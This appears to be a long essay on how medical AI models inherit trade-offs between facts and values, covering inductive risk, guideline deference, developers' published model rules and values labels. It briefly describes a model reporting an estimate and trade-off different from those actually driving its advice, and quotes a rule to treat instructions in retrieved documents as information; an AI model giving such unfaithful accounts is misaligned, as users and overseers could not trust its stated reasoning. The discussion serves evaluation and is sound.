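A researcher who traced a model's cut-off for recommending statins to one document would still not know whether the model had learned a factual claim or a value judgement from it. The model could recommend statins more often because the document exaggerates the risk of heart attacks or because it plays down the burden of taking a daily pill. The difference matters to patients because evidence can correct an exaggerated risk but can't settle how much a daily pill should bother them.

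### Two doctors who never disagree

Under the threshold formula, a doctor treats when the odds of disease multiplied by *B* / *H* exceed one, where *B* is the benefit of treating a sick patient and *H* is the harm of treating a healthy one. Halving the odds and doubling *B* / *H* therefore leaves every decision unchanged.

Suppose Dr Ali gives a patient a 10% chance of having a disease and thinks *B* is nine times *H*. Dr Berg gives the same patient a 5% chance and thinks *B* is 19 times *H*. The odds are 1 to 9 for Dr Ali and 1 to 19 for Dr Berg, so multiplying the odds by *B*/*H* gives one for each of them, and both are undecided. If Dr Berg's odds are lower than Dr Ali's by the same factor for every patient, they always reach the same decision.

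| Dr Ali's probability | Dr Berg's probability | Odds × *B* / *H* for both | Decision of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 0.47 | Don't treat |
| 10% | 5% | 1 | Undecided |
| 20% | 10.6% | 2.25 | Treat |
| 50% | 32.1% | 9 | Treat |

Two doctors can disagree about how likely a disease is and how bad it is to miss it, yet make the same treatment decisions because the two disagreements cancel out. Watching them treat another thousand patients would not show which doctor held which views.

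Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, gives the general rule for choosing between two actions. Each hypothesis's probability is multiplied by the difference in utility between the actions if that hypothesis is true, and the results are added up. Even with more than two possibilities, an observer who sees only the choices learns about these products, not about the separate probabilities and utilities.

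Economists often try to measure probabilities with bets instead. If a man will pay up to £10 for a ticket that pays £100 if he turns out to have a disease, he seems to put the chance at 10%. But suppose the disease would stop him working and make each pound worth twice as much to him. He would then pay the same £10 if he put the chance at only 5.3%, which is half the odds. This is state-dependent utility, where the value of something depends on how the world turns out. Leonard Savage's influential 1954 theory gets a single set of probabilities from a person's choices only by assuming that utility does not work this way. Treatment decisions rarely fit that assumption, because the same pill is worth more to a sick patient than to a healthy one.

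Dr Ali and Dr Berg are both assumed to be rational. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that the problem gets worse without that assumption. The paper divides an agent into a reward function, which scores its possible actions, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the agent's biases. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because some planner would always produce that behaviour from that reward function. A model that recommends statins above a 10% risk could want to protect patients and plan well, or it could want to harm them and always choose the action it scores lowest.

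Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the backwards one, which is about as simple as the sensible one because it only reverses the signs of the reward and the planner. Some absurd explanations are simpler still, such as that the agent values nothing and just behaves as it does. This part of the argument is not a strict proof, since simplicity depends on the computer language used to measure it. More observation doesn't help either, because the argument already assumes that the observer knows everything the agent would do. The observer has to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call "normative assumptions" about what the agent values or how it reasons. People make such assumptions about each other all the time, and often agree on who is being irrational.

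Yamin and colleagues' method for estimating the penalties implicit in models' choices relies on an assumption of this kind. It treats a model's departures from the best choice as random. If a model instead systematically deferred, for example whenever a case description was long, the method would underestimate its penalty for deferring.

### What breaks the tie

The easiest way to tell Dr Ali from Dr Berg is to ask them for their probabilities. If Dr Ali says 10% and starts treating at that probability, his *B* / *H* must be nine. Yamin and colleagues asked models for probabilities separately for this reason. The method works only if the stated probability is the one used to make the decision, and a model could give a textbook figure that it doesn't use in its advice. Jeffrey had a similar worry about bets. He compared the odds a person accepts to the height of mercury in a thermometer, which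 reliably indicates temperature only within a certain range.

Outcome data can show which doctor's estimate was accurate, but not what either doctor believed. Suppose that of 1,000 patients to whom Dr Ali gave a 10% chance of having the disease, 50 turn out to have it. Dr Berg's estimate of 5% was right, and following Dr Ali's advice means treating 19 healthy people for each sick one, although he was willing to treat only nine. Once he knows this, he should stop treating such patients. If he carries on, either he doesn't believe the data or he minds missing the disease more than he admitted.

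A reasonable test of whether two people differ in their values is therefore to give them the same facts and see whether they still disagree. The test separates facts from values less well in language models, since Yamin and colleagues found that giving a model a probability also changed the costs implied by its decisions.

### Rudner, Jeffrey and the cost of a mistake

So far the probabilities themselves have counted as facts. Some philosophers doubt that they are free of value judgements, because of what they call inductive risk, the chance of harm from accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, set out the best-known version of the argument:

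1. Scientists, as part of their work, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis.
3. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad a mistake would be.
5. How bad a mistake would be is an ethical question, so scientists make value judgements as part of their work.

Rudner compares a drug that might contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. If wrongly passing the drug is 999 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, a manufacturer should be at least 99.9% sure that the drug is harmless before passing it. If wrongly passing the buckles is only four times as bad as wrongly rejecting them, being 80% sure that they are sound is enough.

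The fourth premise seems false of many scientists. A researcher who calls a result significant at the 5% level may do so because everyone else does, without considering the consequences of error. Magnus (2022), in *The scope of inductive risk*, accepts that such cases are a problem for Rudner's argument if it concerns a scientist's personal values. But the values behind the choice may belong to institutions or to people in the past. This closely resembles an inherited trade-off, and it applies just as well to a model that uses a convention from its training text.

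Jeffrey rejects the first premise. In his example, a doctor needs to be 99.9% sure that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus before giving it to a child, while a vet needs to be only 95% sure before giving it to a pet monkey. If the evidence makes it 98% likely that the batch is free of live virus, the vet should use it and the doctor should not. A scientist who simply accepts or rejects the batch therefore misleads one of them. Applying the strictest standard to everyone gives the wrong answer to everyone with less at stake. Jeffrey concludes that the scientist should report the 98% and let the doctor and the vet decide.

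Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that to report a probability of 98% is to accept the hypothesis that the probability is 98%, which also requires a standard of proof. Jeffrey answers that it is not a scientist's job to accept hypotheses, including those about probabilities. This answer is weak, since a scientist has to write down some number. Jeffrey counts Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his own view, and he admits that physics textbooks present their laws without probabilities.

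Jeffrey's argument is still strong against giving a single verdict to a mixed audience. Guidelines have mixed audiences, and a general-purpose model has a more varied one than any scientist had in 1956. Any standard of proof the model applies before calling a treatment effective will be too strict for some users and too lenient for others.

### Judgements inside the data

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that scientists can't avoid value judgements by reporting probabilities, because they have already made such judgements in producing them. Her main example is a 1978 study of the pollutant dioxin by toxicologists at Dow Chemical, who gave female rats various doses for two years and then examined slides of their livers for tumours.

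Pathologists have counted the tumours on the rat liver slides from the dioxin study at least three times, for Dow, for the US Environmental Protection Agency and, in 1990, at the request of the paper industry. They got different numbers each time. In 1990 seven pathologists disagreed about how to classify some of the growths, so they voted, and four votes out of seven counted as a consensus. A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will make dioxin look safer than one who calls them all cancerous. The usual way to prevent this bias is to hide from the pathologists which rats got which dose, but here the higher doses had visibly damaged the livers, so they could tell. Douglas reports that Maine relaxed its regulation after the 1990 review.

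Interpreting the results involved another choice. At the lowest dose, the rats had no significant increase in cancer. This could mean that dioxin is harmless below some threshold, or that the study was too small to detect the harm. In a group of 50 rats, a dose that gives one rat in 100 an extra tumour has a 60% chance of producing no extra tumours. Countries that assumed a threshold allowed roughly 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that assumed the risk falls steadily with the dose.

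Douglas argues that values have no bearing on whether evidence supports a hypothesis, so scientists may not believe whatever suits them. In her view, values matter in deciding which mistakes to guard against when the evidence is ambiguous. They hardly matter if there is almost no doubt or if an error would harm nobody outside the field. This limits her conclusion, but medical and environmental guidelines include many cases in which the evidence is ambiguous and an error could harm the public.

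The dioxin example supports Douglas's argument against Jeffrey. A regulator who receives a single probability of cancer can apply his own values to that number, but he can't undo a pathologist's decision about a borderline slide if he never hears of it.

### How much careful wording can do

Betz (2013) points out in *In defence of the value free ideal* that the argument from inductive risk assumes scientists must choose between plain statements, such as "dioxin causes cancer" and "dioxin does not cause cancer". They could make hedged statements instead. In the dioxin case, they could report all three tumour counts, apply both low-dose models, and repeat the analysis at three significance levels. This would give 18 results, from which a regulator could see how much each choice matters.

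Douglas answered this in a 2009 book, which Betz quotes. Someone who reports an uncertainty must decide that the report is itself accurate enough, which is another value judgement. Betz replies that scientists can keep weakening their claims until the remaining doubt has no practical importance. Nobody needs to weigh the consequences of error before stating that coal burns. A claim such as "we can't rule out an effect at this dose" can be about as certain, even when little is known about the dose.

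He takes as his model the guidance that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives its authors. If scientists understand a process poorly, they report only that. If they know whether a quantity will rise or fall but not by how much, they report the direction. They give a full set of probabilities only when the evidence supports one. The US Preventive Services Task Force similarly gives an I grade when evidence is insufficient. But it must still decide how much evidence is sufficient, and the disagreement between American and British bodies over mammograms shows that reasonable panels set that threshold differently.

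A more serious problem is that very safe claims are often useless. "A statin may or may not prevent your heart attack" is beyond dispute, and no patient could act on it. Ward and Creel (2024), in *To Hedge or Not to Hedge*, find Betz's defence of value-free science unconvincing, but they still think scientists often have a good political reason to hedge. On their view, hedging can be worthwhile even if some value judgements remain, because it can turn a scientific claim into one that members of the public can use to justify policies to each other.

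Other recent work also defends partial rather than complete separation. Stamenkovic (2024), in *Straightening the 'value-laden turn'*, argues for minimising, rather than eliminating, the influence of outside values when scientists accept or reject claims. Uygun Tunc and Tunc (2025) defend freedom from values as a long-run ideal for controlling errors across a scientific community. That may be a good account of physics, but a woman deciding whether to have a mammogram this year can't wait for the community to correct its errors. *A (Consequence-Oriented) critique of the argument from inductive risk* argues that Douglas's own concern for society is a reason against having individual scientists weigh social consequences.

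Advisers may be less able than researchers to avoid value judgements. Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, revives Rudner's conclusion for government advisers, partly by examining the form in which they must report their results. GRADE panels, for example, must rate the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low, so a panel whose confidence falls between two ratings must decide whether overstating or understating it would be worse.

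Language models face the same choice whenever they pick a word such as "probably", and they acquire their standard for it differently at each stage of training. Pre-training rewards a model for matching its text, so it doesn't in itself favour false alarms over missed diseases or the reverse, though the text may. Later in training, a rubric that takes off two points for a missed cancer and one for a needless scan directly teaches the model to treat the first error as twice as bad. Sterkenburg (2026) reaches a similarly mixed conclusion about machine learning in general, finding that some arguments that its algorithms must contain values are too quick, but that putting the algorithms into practice inevitably involves value judgements.

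### From an event rate to the word "safe"

How much of a value judgement remains depends on the kind of claim. The result of a single trial is close to a plain fact. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 people taking a placebo have a definite heart attack or stroke, compared with 30 of 1,000 taking a statin, a 25% reduction. If the doctors who reviewed the records also found four borderline events in the placebo group and six in the statin group, including them would give 44 and 36, an 18% reduction. A report can avoid judging whether to count the borderline events by printing both figures, though this is less convenient than a single number.

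A pooled estimate requires more choices, beginning with which studies to include. The Zurich researchers counted muscle damage as a harm of statins and the Task Force did not, because only the Zurich researchers included observational studies. Whether observational studies are reliable is mainly a scientific question, but how reliable they must be before a harm counts depends partly on whether it is worse to frighten patients with a side effect that doesn't exist or to hide one that does. A review could give the result with and without each doubtful study, but ten such choices would produce 1,024 results, and a reader would need someone to pick out the ones that matter.

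The choice of outcomes contains a larger value judgement, because it determines what counts as a benefit. Yu and colleagues describe a standard equation that estimates kidney function from a blood test. Until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting the result for Black patients, which made the estimates match direct measurements more closely. In 2020, major hospitals began to object, partly because the adjustment could delay Black patients' eligibility for a transplant. A national task force then recommended a new equation without race, to balance accuracy and equity.

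Most of that dispute can be stated as facts. A report could list how accurate each equation is for each group and how many people in each group would qualify for a transplant under it. But a laboratory has to print one number on a patient's results, so somebody must decide how much accuracy to give up for equity. Even a full list would also omit outcomes that nobody measured. If researchers never asked patients in a drug's trials how tired they felt, the list would have no information on tiredness for a reader who cares most about it.

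Statin trials often count heart attacks, strokes and coronary deaths together as "events", which treats a mild heart attack as equal to a death. Reporting each outcome separately removes that judgement, but each category then contains fewer cases, so the estimates are less certain.

A definition can contain a value judgement even when the word it defines sounds purely factual. In 2017 American cardiologists lowered the cut-off for hypertension, or high blood pressure, from 140/90 to 130/80. The share of American adults with the condition rose from about 32% to 46% without any change in their blood pressure. European cardiologists kept 140/90, so a man with a reading of 135/85 has hypertension in Boston but not in Paris. The risk of a stroke rises gradually with blood pressure, with no natural break to mark where disease begins. Cut-offs also differed for the boy whose growth hormone counted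 as low in the United States but normal in many other countries.

Once a reader knows the cut-off, "he has hypertension" is a factual statement again. A doctor or model could also leave the word out and tell the man his reading, his risk of a stroke and how much a drug would lower that risk. He would lose little that he needs to make a decision. Insurers, hospitals and researchers would lose more, because they use diagnoses to settle claims, organise care and count cases. The word "hypertension" also suggests a need for treatment that the definition alone doesn't establish. The 2017 change added about 14 percentage points to the share of adults with hypertension, but only about two to the share for whom the guideline recommended drugs.

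Betz's defence does not cover words like these. He tries to answer the argument from inductive risk, but leaves for another occasion the distinct argument that some concepts mix description and evaluation too thoroughly for anyone to separate them. "Hypertension" is a fairly easy case because a number can replace it, but "safe" is harder.

Sometimes "safe" means that a dose has no harmful effect at all, which is a factual claim but a hard one to establish. The rats on the lowest dose of dioxin had no significant increase in cancer, but a 1% increase would have gone unnoticed, and the same increase in a million people would be 10,000 cancers. More often, "safe" means that the risk is low enough to accept. A regulator can replace the word with the risk itself, such as one extra cancer per million people over a lifetime. This keeps all the information about the danger but drops the judgement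 that it is acceptable, which was the reason for using the word. A parent who asks whether the tap water is safe usually wants to know whether to let a child drink it. A figure answers that question only if the parent knows what to compare it with. One in a million looks tiny next to the risk of driving but large next to the risk of being hit by a meteorite, so choosing the comparison requires a value judgement.

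### How far a model could split its answer

Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, suggests that advisers state social values as separate premises, without endorsing them, and offer several policies that serve different goals. A model could do something similar for one patient. For the 60-year-old smoker whose ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke was 8%, a statin that cuts this risk by a quarter would prevent two events among 100 men like him, so his estimated chance of benefit is one in 50. The value judgement is whether ten years of daily pills would be less than one fiftieth as bad for him as a heart attack or stroke.

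The estimate would still contain some value judgements. It counts a heart attack and a stroke as equal, relies on one risk calculator and leaves out diabetes. A model can't list every such judgement, but it can check which ones would change the decision. If statins cause one extra case of diabetes per 100 people, as the American cardiologists assumed, and a heart attack or stroke is five times as bad as diabetes, that case cancels a tenth of the benefit. The largest burden worth accepting then falls from one fiftieth of an event to about one fifty-sixth. A man who hardly minds taking pills can ignore the difference, but the model should mention it to one who is nearly undecided.

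This is a more modest aim than Betz's. The estimate has to be free of hidden judgements large enough to reverse the advice, but it doesn't have to be as certain as the fact that coal burns. That seems achievable for a statin. It would be much harder for the psychiatric patient whom doctors might hold against his will, because people disagree about whether detention is itself a harm, and event rates can't settle that disagreement.

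The two doctors are a reason not to trust such a split without testing it. A model that recommends the statin could report an 8% risk and a plausible trade-off even if its advice came from a different estimate and trade-off, just as Dr Ali's decisions would fit Dr Berg's explanation. Changing one part at a time would expose some of these cases. If the smoker tells the model that ten years of pills would be one thirtieth as bad as an event, it should stop recommending the statin, because the burden now exceeds the one-in-50 benefit. If he then corrects his risk to 16%, the benefit doubles to one in 25 and the model should recommend the statin again. A model whose advice doesn't change at these points is not using the estimate and trade-off it reports.

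## Whether models should keep the trade-offs they inherit

If the smoker's ten-year risk is 12%, a model that follows the US Preventive Services Task Force will recommend a statin. That advice relies on the Task Force's view of how many people should take a pill for ten years to prevent one heart attack or stroke. Tracing the advice to its source doesn't show whether the model should rely on that view. But a model that doesn't follow the Task Force still has to get a trade-off from its developer, its raters, the rest of its training text or the man himself.

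### The argument for deference

The case for following an official body has three premises:

1. The body had the authority to settle the trade-off.
2. The user falls under that body.
3. The body's judgement is better than the developer's or the model's.

If all three are true, the model should apply the body's trade-off.

NICE has a good claim to authority. Parliament gave it its powers, it needed a minister's direction to adopt its current price range, and a voter who thinks the NHS pays too little for a year of healthy life can vote for someone else. The consensus on short stature came from specialists who had expertise but no public mandate. Even NICE's authority extends only to what the NHS should buy, not to what patients do with their own savings.

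Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) argues that people should follow an authority if doing so helps them act better on the reasons they already have than their own judgement would, except where deciding for themselves matters more than deciding well. By this test, the smoker should accept the panel's estimate that a statin cuts his risk by a quarter. He has much less reason to accept its view of how burdensome a daily pill is, since he knows more about that than the panel does. But when a factory manager asks a model whether to install a pollution filter, the manager's dislike of the expense is no reason to value the neighbours' lives less than the regulator does, because the neighbours bear the risk.

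Users often live outside the jurisdiction of the body whose advice they get. A woman in Leeds who receives American advice on mammograms has no vote in the United States, and the advice may be based partly on American disease rates that don't apply to her.

Whether a guideline panel's judgement is better depends on what would replace it. A panel usually reviews the evidence, declares its members' interests and records its reasons. A developer may settle the same trade-off through a few dozen contractors without noticing it. Chandak and colleagues point out that society trusts doctors with value judgements because professional ethics bind them, and that trust in algorithms has no similar basis. Still, a careful process doesn't make a panel expert in what each patient values. Kaul and Khurshid cite a 2022 study which found that doctors may follow guidelines less closely when treating their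 own relatives. They suggest doctors take a more personal approach with people they know well. But doctors may also be less objective about their families, so this is weak evidence against guidelines.

Equal treatment is another reason for models to defer to official criteria when patients share a budget. Suppose a hospital can afford to give 100 patients an expensive drug, and its model relaxes the criteria for anyone who argues. Patients who argue well would then get the drug ahead of sicker ones. The argument is much weaker for a cheap statin, because one patient's choice to take it leaves no less for anyone else.

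### What the law expects of doctors

A hospital might want its model to follow guidelines as protection against lawsuits. In the United States, the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and professors, publishes "restatements" of the law that courts often follow but don't have to. Its members approved one on medical malpractice in 2024. Under this restatement, according to Kaul and Khurshid, following a guideline may clear a doctor of malpractice, but departing from one is not malpractice in itself.

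This asymmetry still encourages caution. Suppose a guideline suits 80 of a doctor's 100 patients, and she can recognise the 20 it doesn't suit. The law allows her to treat those 20 differently, but she has a ready-made defence only if she follows the guideline for all 100. Kaul and Khurshid worry that a model which bases its answers on guidelines will likewise give advice that is "merely defensible rather than accurate". The rules for doctors don't settle how courts will treat the developer of such a model.

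Drug labels have even less claim to be a standard of care. Their legal purpose is to limit how manufacturers market a drug, and several American courts have held that they don't define good treatment. In some fields, 30% to 80% of drug use is for purposes not listed on the label. A model that treated labels as the limit of acceptable medicine would reject much of what doctors routinely do.

British law gives the patient's values a formal role. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), an obstetrician had not told a diabetic woman that her baby's shoulders had a 9% to 10% chance of getting stuck during birth. The doctor thought that serious harm was unlikely, and that most women would choose a caesarean if told about the risk. The Supreme Court ruled that doctors must disclose any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position, or that particular patient, would probably consider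 significant. A doctor who passed on a model's recommendation without mentioning such a risk could break the law, even if the recommendation matched a guideline. NICE tells professionals to consider its guidelines alongside each patient's needs, preferences and values, and says that the guidelines are not mandatory.

### Objections to deference

A rule that is right for most people can be wrong for an individual. If 70 of every 100 informed patients would want a treatment, a model that recommends it to everyone gives the wrong advice to 30. A model that instead guesses what each patient wants does better only if it guesses correctly more than 70% of the time. If it is right 60% of the time, it gives the wrong advice to 40. For a strong recommendation that 95 in 100 patients would accept, it would have to be right more than 95% of the time. This is a reason for models to follow strong recommendations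 by default and ask patients about conditional ones, but a poor reason to ignore a preference the patient has already stated.

Panels also have conflicts of interest. Most of the people who wrote the consensus on short stature, for example, had ties to drug companies. Developers have conflicts too, because they may sell their models to hospitals and insurers. Harvard Magazine quotes Isaac Kohane's estimate that a 3% fall in the rate at which insurers authorise care could "redirect billions" of dollars. An insurer would therefore gain a great deal from a model with a slightly stricter default. A panel at least publishes its members' interests, so a developer could give more weight to panels that exclude people with a financial stake.

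Guidelines become outdated as well. Kaul and Khurshid criticise a plan that OpenEvidence, the search service for doctors, produced for a real patient at the Mayo Clinic. It relied on 2018 guidelines that used a widely available blood measure, and ignored more precise laboratory results. Newer evidence does not always make the old trade-off obsolete, though. Suppose a panel recommends statins at a 10% risk because it is willing to treat 40 people to prevent one event, and a new trial shows that the drug cuts risk by a third instead of a quarter. The same willingness now implies a cut-off of 7.5%, because

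0.075 × 1/3 = 1/40

A model could update the fact and keep the panel's value judgement. This works only if the panel chose its cut-off by that calculation, and panels often choose their published cut-offs less systematically.

A model can repeat one judgement to a great many people. Chandak and colleagues warn that a model deployed without checks would "amplify its particular values to patients at scale". Suppose 60% of doctors recommend a treatment that turns out to do more harm than good. If ten million patients consult different doctors, six million get bad advice, but all ten million get it if they consult a model that has adopted the majority view. Researchers may also take longer to discover the mistake, because few untreated patients are left for comparison.

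Guidelines are meant to reduce variation too, and some of the variation in care depends only on which doctor a patient happens to see. A developer can also correct a model faster than a health service can retrain its doctors. But doctors often depart from guidelines, so a model that always followed them could make medicine far more uniform than the guidelines have.

### Whose values should count instead

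In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow the norms of its social role, not simply its users' preferences. In their view, a good assistant doesn't presume to know a person's values. If the options are hard to compare, it helps the person make an informed choice without pretending to know which is best. It also respects the interests of others. Systems that affect many people should follow standards those people have negotiated or would agree to.

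On this view, a model should apply NICE's limit when it helps an NHS committee spend a budget, but only report the limit when it advises a patient. The opposite answers GPT-4 gave about growth hormone when acting as a doctor and as an insurer might then be acceptable, if the insurer's own rules were justifiable. But professional bodies largely define what a good doctor does, so a model that follows the norms of the role may end up following the guideline anyway. People may also disagree about what they would agree to. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that agreement matters less when a system hardly affects anyone except its user, since each person can then use one that reflects their own goals, but this reply doesn't extend from statins to a shared drug budget.

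Nay (2022), in *Law Informs Code*, proposes public law as the main source of society's values for AI. He argues that democratic legal systems have an agreed test, settled precedents and an accepted procedure for revision, all of which ethical theories lack. Law also contains evidence about risk. A ban on using a phone while driving, for example, suggests that legislators think the danger outweighs the convenience. By the same reasoning, a model that helps write a pollution rule should use the regulator's value of a statistical life instead of one its developer prefers.

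Nay concedes that law partly reflects political power, that it may leave out the views of marginalised groups, and that supposedly independent agencies can be politically biased. He also accepts that law doesn't address many values, and would let an AI system's user choose an ethical framework for those. His proposal therefore strongly supports limits that protect other people, but offers little guidance on whether a man should take a statin, especially since most clinical guidelines aren't laws.

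In *Computer Knows Best?* (2019), the bioethicist Rosalind McDougall argued for "value-flexible" systems, which rank treatments by what the individual patient cares about. She objected that Watson for Oncology ranked them by a fixed goal, such as the longest survival, although some patients would give up months of life to avoid suffering. Ezio Di Nucci replied that year that McDougall had confused giving advice with making a decision, because a patient can still reject the top-ranked treatment. Patients can reject it, but a ranking affects which options people consider. Value-flexible systems do have a problem when someone else pays, since a patient's wish for a longer life doesn't determine how much of a shared budget the patient should get.

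*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), by Sorensen and colleagues, describes three ways for a model to reflect more than one set of values. An "Overton" model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. A "steerable" model adopts a particular perspective on request. A "distributional" model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 60% of doctors would recommend a treatment, a distributional model recommends it 60% of the time. This is useful for simulating a survey, but the advice an individual patient received would depend on chance.

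Models can present several views, but someone still has to decide which views are reasonable enough to include. *VITAL* (2025), a set of tests on health questions, found that ordinary prompting covered more of the relevant values than Modular Pluralism, a method that combines a main model with others representing particular communities. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to give several perspectives.

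Checking that a model has adopted a requested perspective is harder. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested how well models followed organisations' decision policies. In one area of work, models made similarly accurate decisions but differed greatly in how closely their decision process matched the organisation's. A hospital that checked only a model's recommendations might therefore wrongly conclude that the model had adopted the hospital's priorities.

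Kaul and Khurshid want medical AI to learn less from guidelines and more from what happened to patients. They recommend training on long-term health records and testing models on whether they can predict the results of randomised trials. One available dataset covers about 400,000 critical-care patients, with records from before, during and after intensive care. In the long term, they want AI to help write guidelines. They acknowledge that many records aren't ready for this use and that trials have flaws, so they propose a gradual change.

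Learning from outcomes could correct a guideline that overstates a drug's benefit, but it can't remove the need for a trade-off. Suppose the records show that, for every 100 people treated, a statin prevents two heart attacks or strokes and causes one case of diabetes. A developer who rewards a model for good outcomes must still decide how many cases of diabetes are as bad as one heart attack. If the developer treats the two as equally bad, the model will learn that trade-off from the reward, even without reading a guideline. Kaul and Khurshid themselves leave matters such as social norms and ethics to human judgement.

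### The rules that developers publish

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026 version) describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. It says that Claude's confidence in a claim should depend on the evidence for it, even when scientific or government authorities take a different view, and that Claude should disagree with experts when it has good reason to.

These instructions are easier to apply to facts, such as the benefit of statins, than to trade-offs, which evidence alone can't settle. Other parts of the document are more relevant to trade-offs. Anthropic wants Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. It also wants Claude to be wary of promoting its own views, because Claude talks to so many people that it could make their opinions more alike.

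The constitution also says that Claude should treat instructions inside a retrieved document as information, not as commands, so a guideline that Claude finds through a search doesn't bind it. A company that builds a product with Claude has more influence. Claude should generally follow the company's instructions if they have a plausible business reason, but not if they require withholding information in ways that damage users' interests. A hospital could probably tell Claude to apply NICE's criteria when it plans NHS care, but not to hide from a patient that a rejected drug exists.

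OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI wants its models to follow a chain of command that includes the Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, even if some people disagree with the result. It justifies this by the value of human autonomy and intellectual freedom. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists the rules in the February 2025 version in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Users can override the rule that models should assume an objective point of view, and developers can override the rule that models should provide information without giving regulated advice.

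A model can sensibly aim to be objective about the size of a statin's benefit, but if it followed that rule closely, it would have to let the user judge the burden of taking one. Training may still teach it something different from the published rules if the developer rewards it using scores from tests such as OpenAI's own HealthBench. On that test, a chatbot for Indian women lost marks because it left out American law.

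### Four difficult cases

Suppose an English patient asks about a drug that NICE has rejected. Compared with her current treatment, it adds 0.3 QALY, or between three and four months in full health, and costs £15,000 more. That is £50,000 per QALY, well above what NICE normally accepts. But she has savings and would pay £60,000 for a year in full health, so the drug is worth £18,000 to her. Since 2009, NHS rules have allowed patients to buy extra drugs privately without losing their NHS care, as long as the private treatment takes place separately.

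NICE's decision should affect what a model tells the patient about NHS funding, but not about whether the drug works. The model should also warn her that she may not get the NHS's confidential discount. At £20,000, the drug would no longer be worth buying, even by her own values. Hiding the option from her would not help anyone who can't afford the drug. Some people think it unfair that only richer patients can buy such drugs, but that is an argument about health policy.

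A clinic in a country with no guideline of its own might have $80,000 to spend on statins over ten years. At $20 per person per year, it can treat 400 people. If they all have a 10% risk, the cut-off in the American Task Force's recommendation, the clinic will prevent about ten heart attacks and strokes. If it treats people with a 20% risk first, it will prevent about 20. A model that only repeated the American cut-off could lead the clinic to spend its money on patients who would benefit less.

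The foreign panel's evidence is still useful here, even though its trade-off has no authority. In 2017, GRADE's developers published a procedure for this called ADOLOPMENT, in which a local panel reuses another body's evidence but makes its own judgements about matters such as cost and feasibility. A model could help a clinician do something similar on a small scale. Harvard Magazine reports a different approach from Kohane, who thinks developers can and should tune models to local laws, norms and economic conditions. His Human Values Project aims to compare models' decisions with those of communities in places such as rural India and cities in China and the United States. The comparison could reveal unwritten local priorities, but it could also record habits that come from shortages or prejudice and that local people would like to change.

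A user who gives no location presents a simpler problem. If a 43-year-old woman asks whether she is due for a mammogram, the answer is yes according to the US Preventive Services Task Force and no according to the NHS. The model should ask where she lives, or give both answers and explain why they differ. Guessing from her language is risky, since a question in English could come from either country. The model needs to ask only when the location would change what it recommends. If she has found a lump, she should see a doctor soon wherever she lives, and asking about her country would only delay that advice.

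The hardest case is a body whose advice changes after a government replaces its members. In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on vaccines, and appointed others. In January 2026 the CDC reduced its recommendations for all children to vaccines against 11 diseases, down from 17. For some others, including flu and rotavirus, it told parents to decide with a doctor. Officials justified the change largely by comparing the American schedule with those of other rich countries, particularly Denmark. The American Academy of Pediatrics kept recommending the broader schedule, and medical societies challenged the changes in court.

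Here, the case for deference is stronger on authority than on expertise. An elected government can claim the authority to change the schedule, subject to the courts, and American parents do fall under the CDC. But the change came with new members rather than new trials, so greater expertise is a poor explanation for it. Nay's proposal doesn't settle the matter, because he values law's responsiveness to voters but also warns about political bias in agencies.

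Separating facts from values helps somewhat. Before there was a vaccine, rotavirus put an estimated 55,000 to 70,000 American children in hospital each year. The vaccine causes a bowel blockage in roughly one in 20,000 to one in 100,000 infants, which would be 36 to 180 cases a year if all 3.6 million babies born annually received it. These figures stay the same when a committee is replaced. A government may still give more weight to parents' freedom to choose, although unvaccinated children can infect others.

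A model should report the schedule in force accurately, because the schedule can affect insurance coverage, and should also give the paediatricians' advice and the figures. Developers would be wrong to tell models to ignore any organisation that politicians have changed. NICE's price range also changed for political reasons, as part of a trade deal, and few people would want a model to use the old range when it explains what the NHS will buy. But NICE's range is openly a decision about public money, whereas parents are likely to read a vaccine schedule as medical advice about what is best for their child. If the evidence behind that advice hasn't changed, a model has little reason to change what it tells them about the benefits and risks.

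## Disclosing a trade-off and letting the user change it

A developer could disclose whichever trade-off its model applies. A hospital could then compare models before buying one, and a patient could ask for advice that reflects his own priorities instead.

### A label for values

In *The Missing Dimension in Clinical AI* (*NEJM AI*, 2026), Isaac Kohane, Susan Wolf and colleagues propose a "Values In the Model" label for medical AI, similar to the nutrition label on food. Some tools may prioritise saving money, while others prioritise the patient's wishes or aggressive treatment, according to the University of Minnesota's introduction to the article, *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* The label would show what a particular tool prioritises.

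Developers would supply part of the label, disclosing, for example, whether they had trained a system to recommend more procedures or prompted it to save money. The rest would come from testing the system on a large library of cases in which values conflict. Clinicians, patients, insurers, ethicists and others would answer the same cases, and the label would show how closely the system matched the majority in each group.

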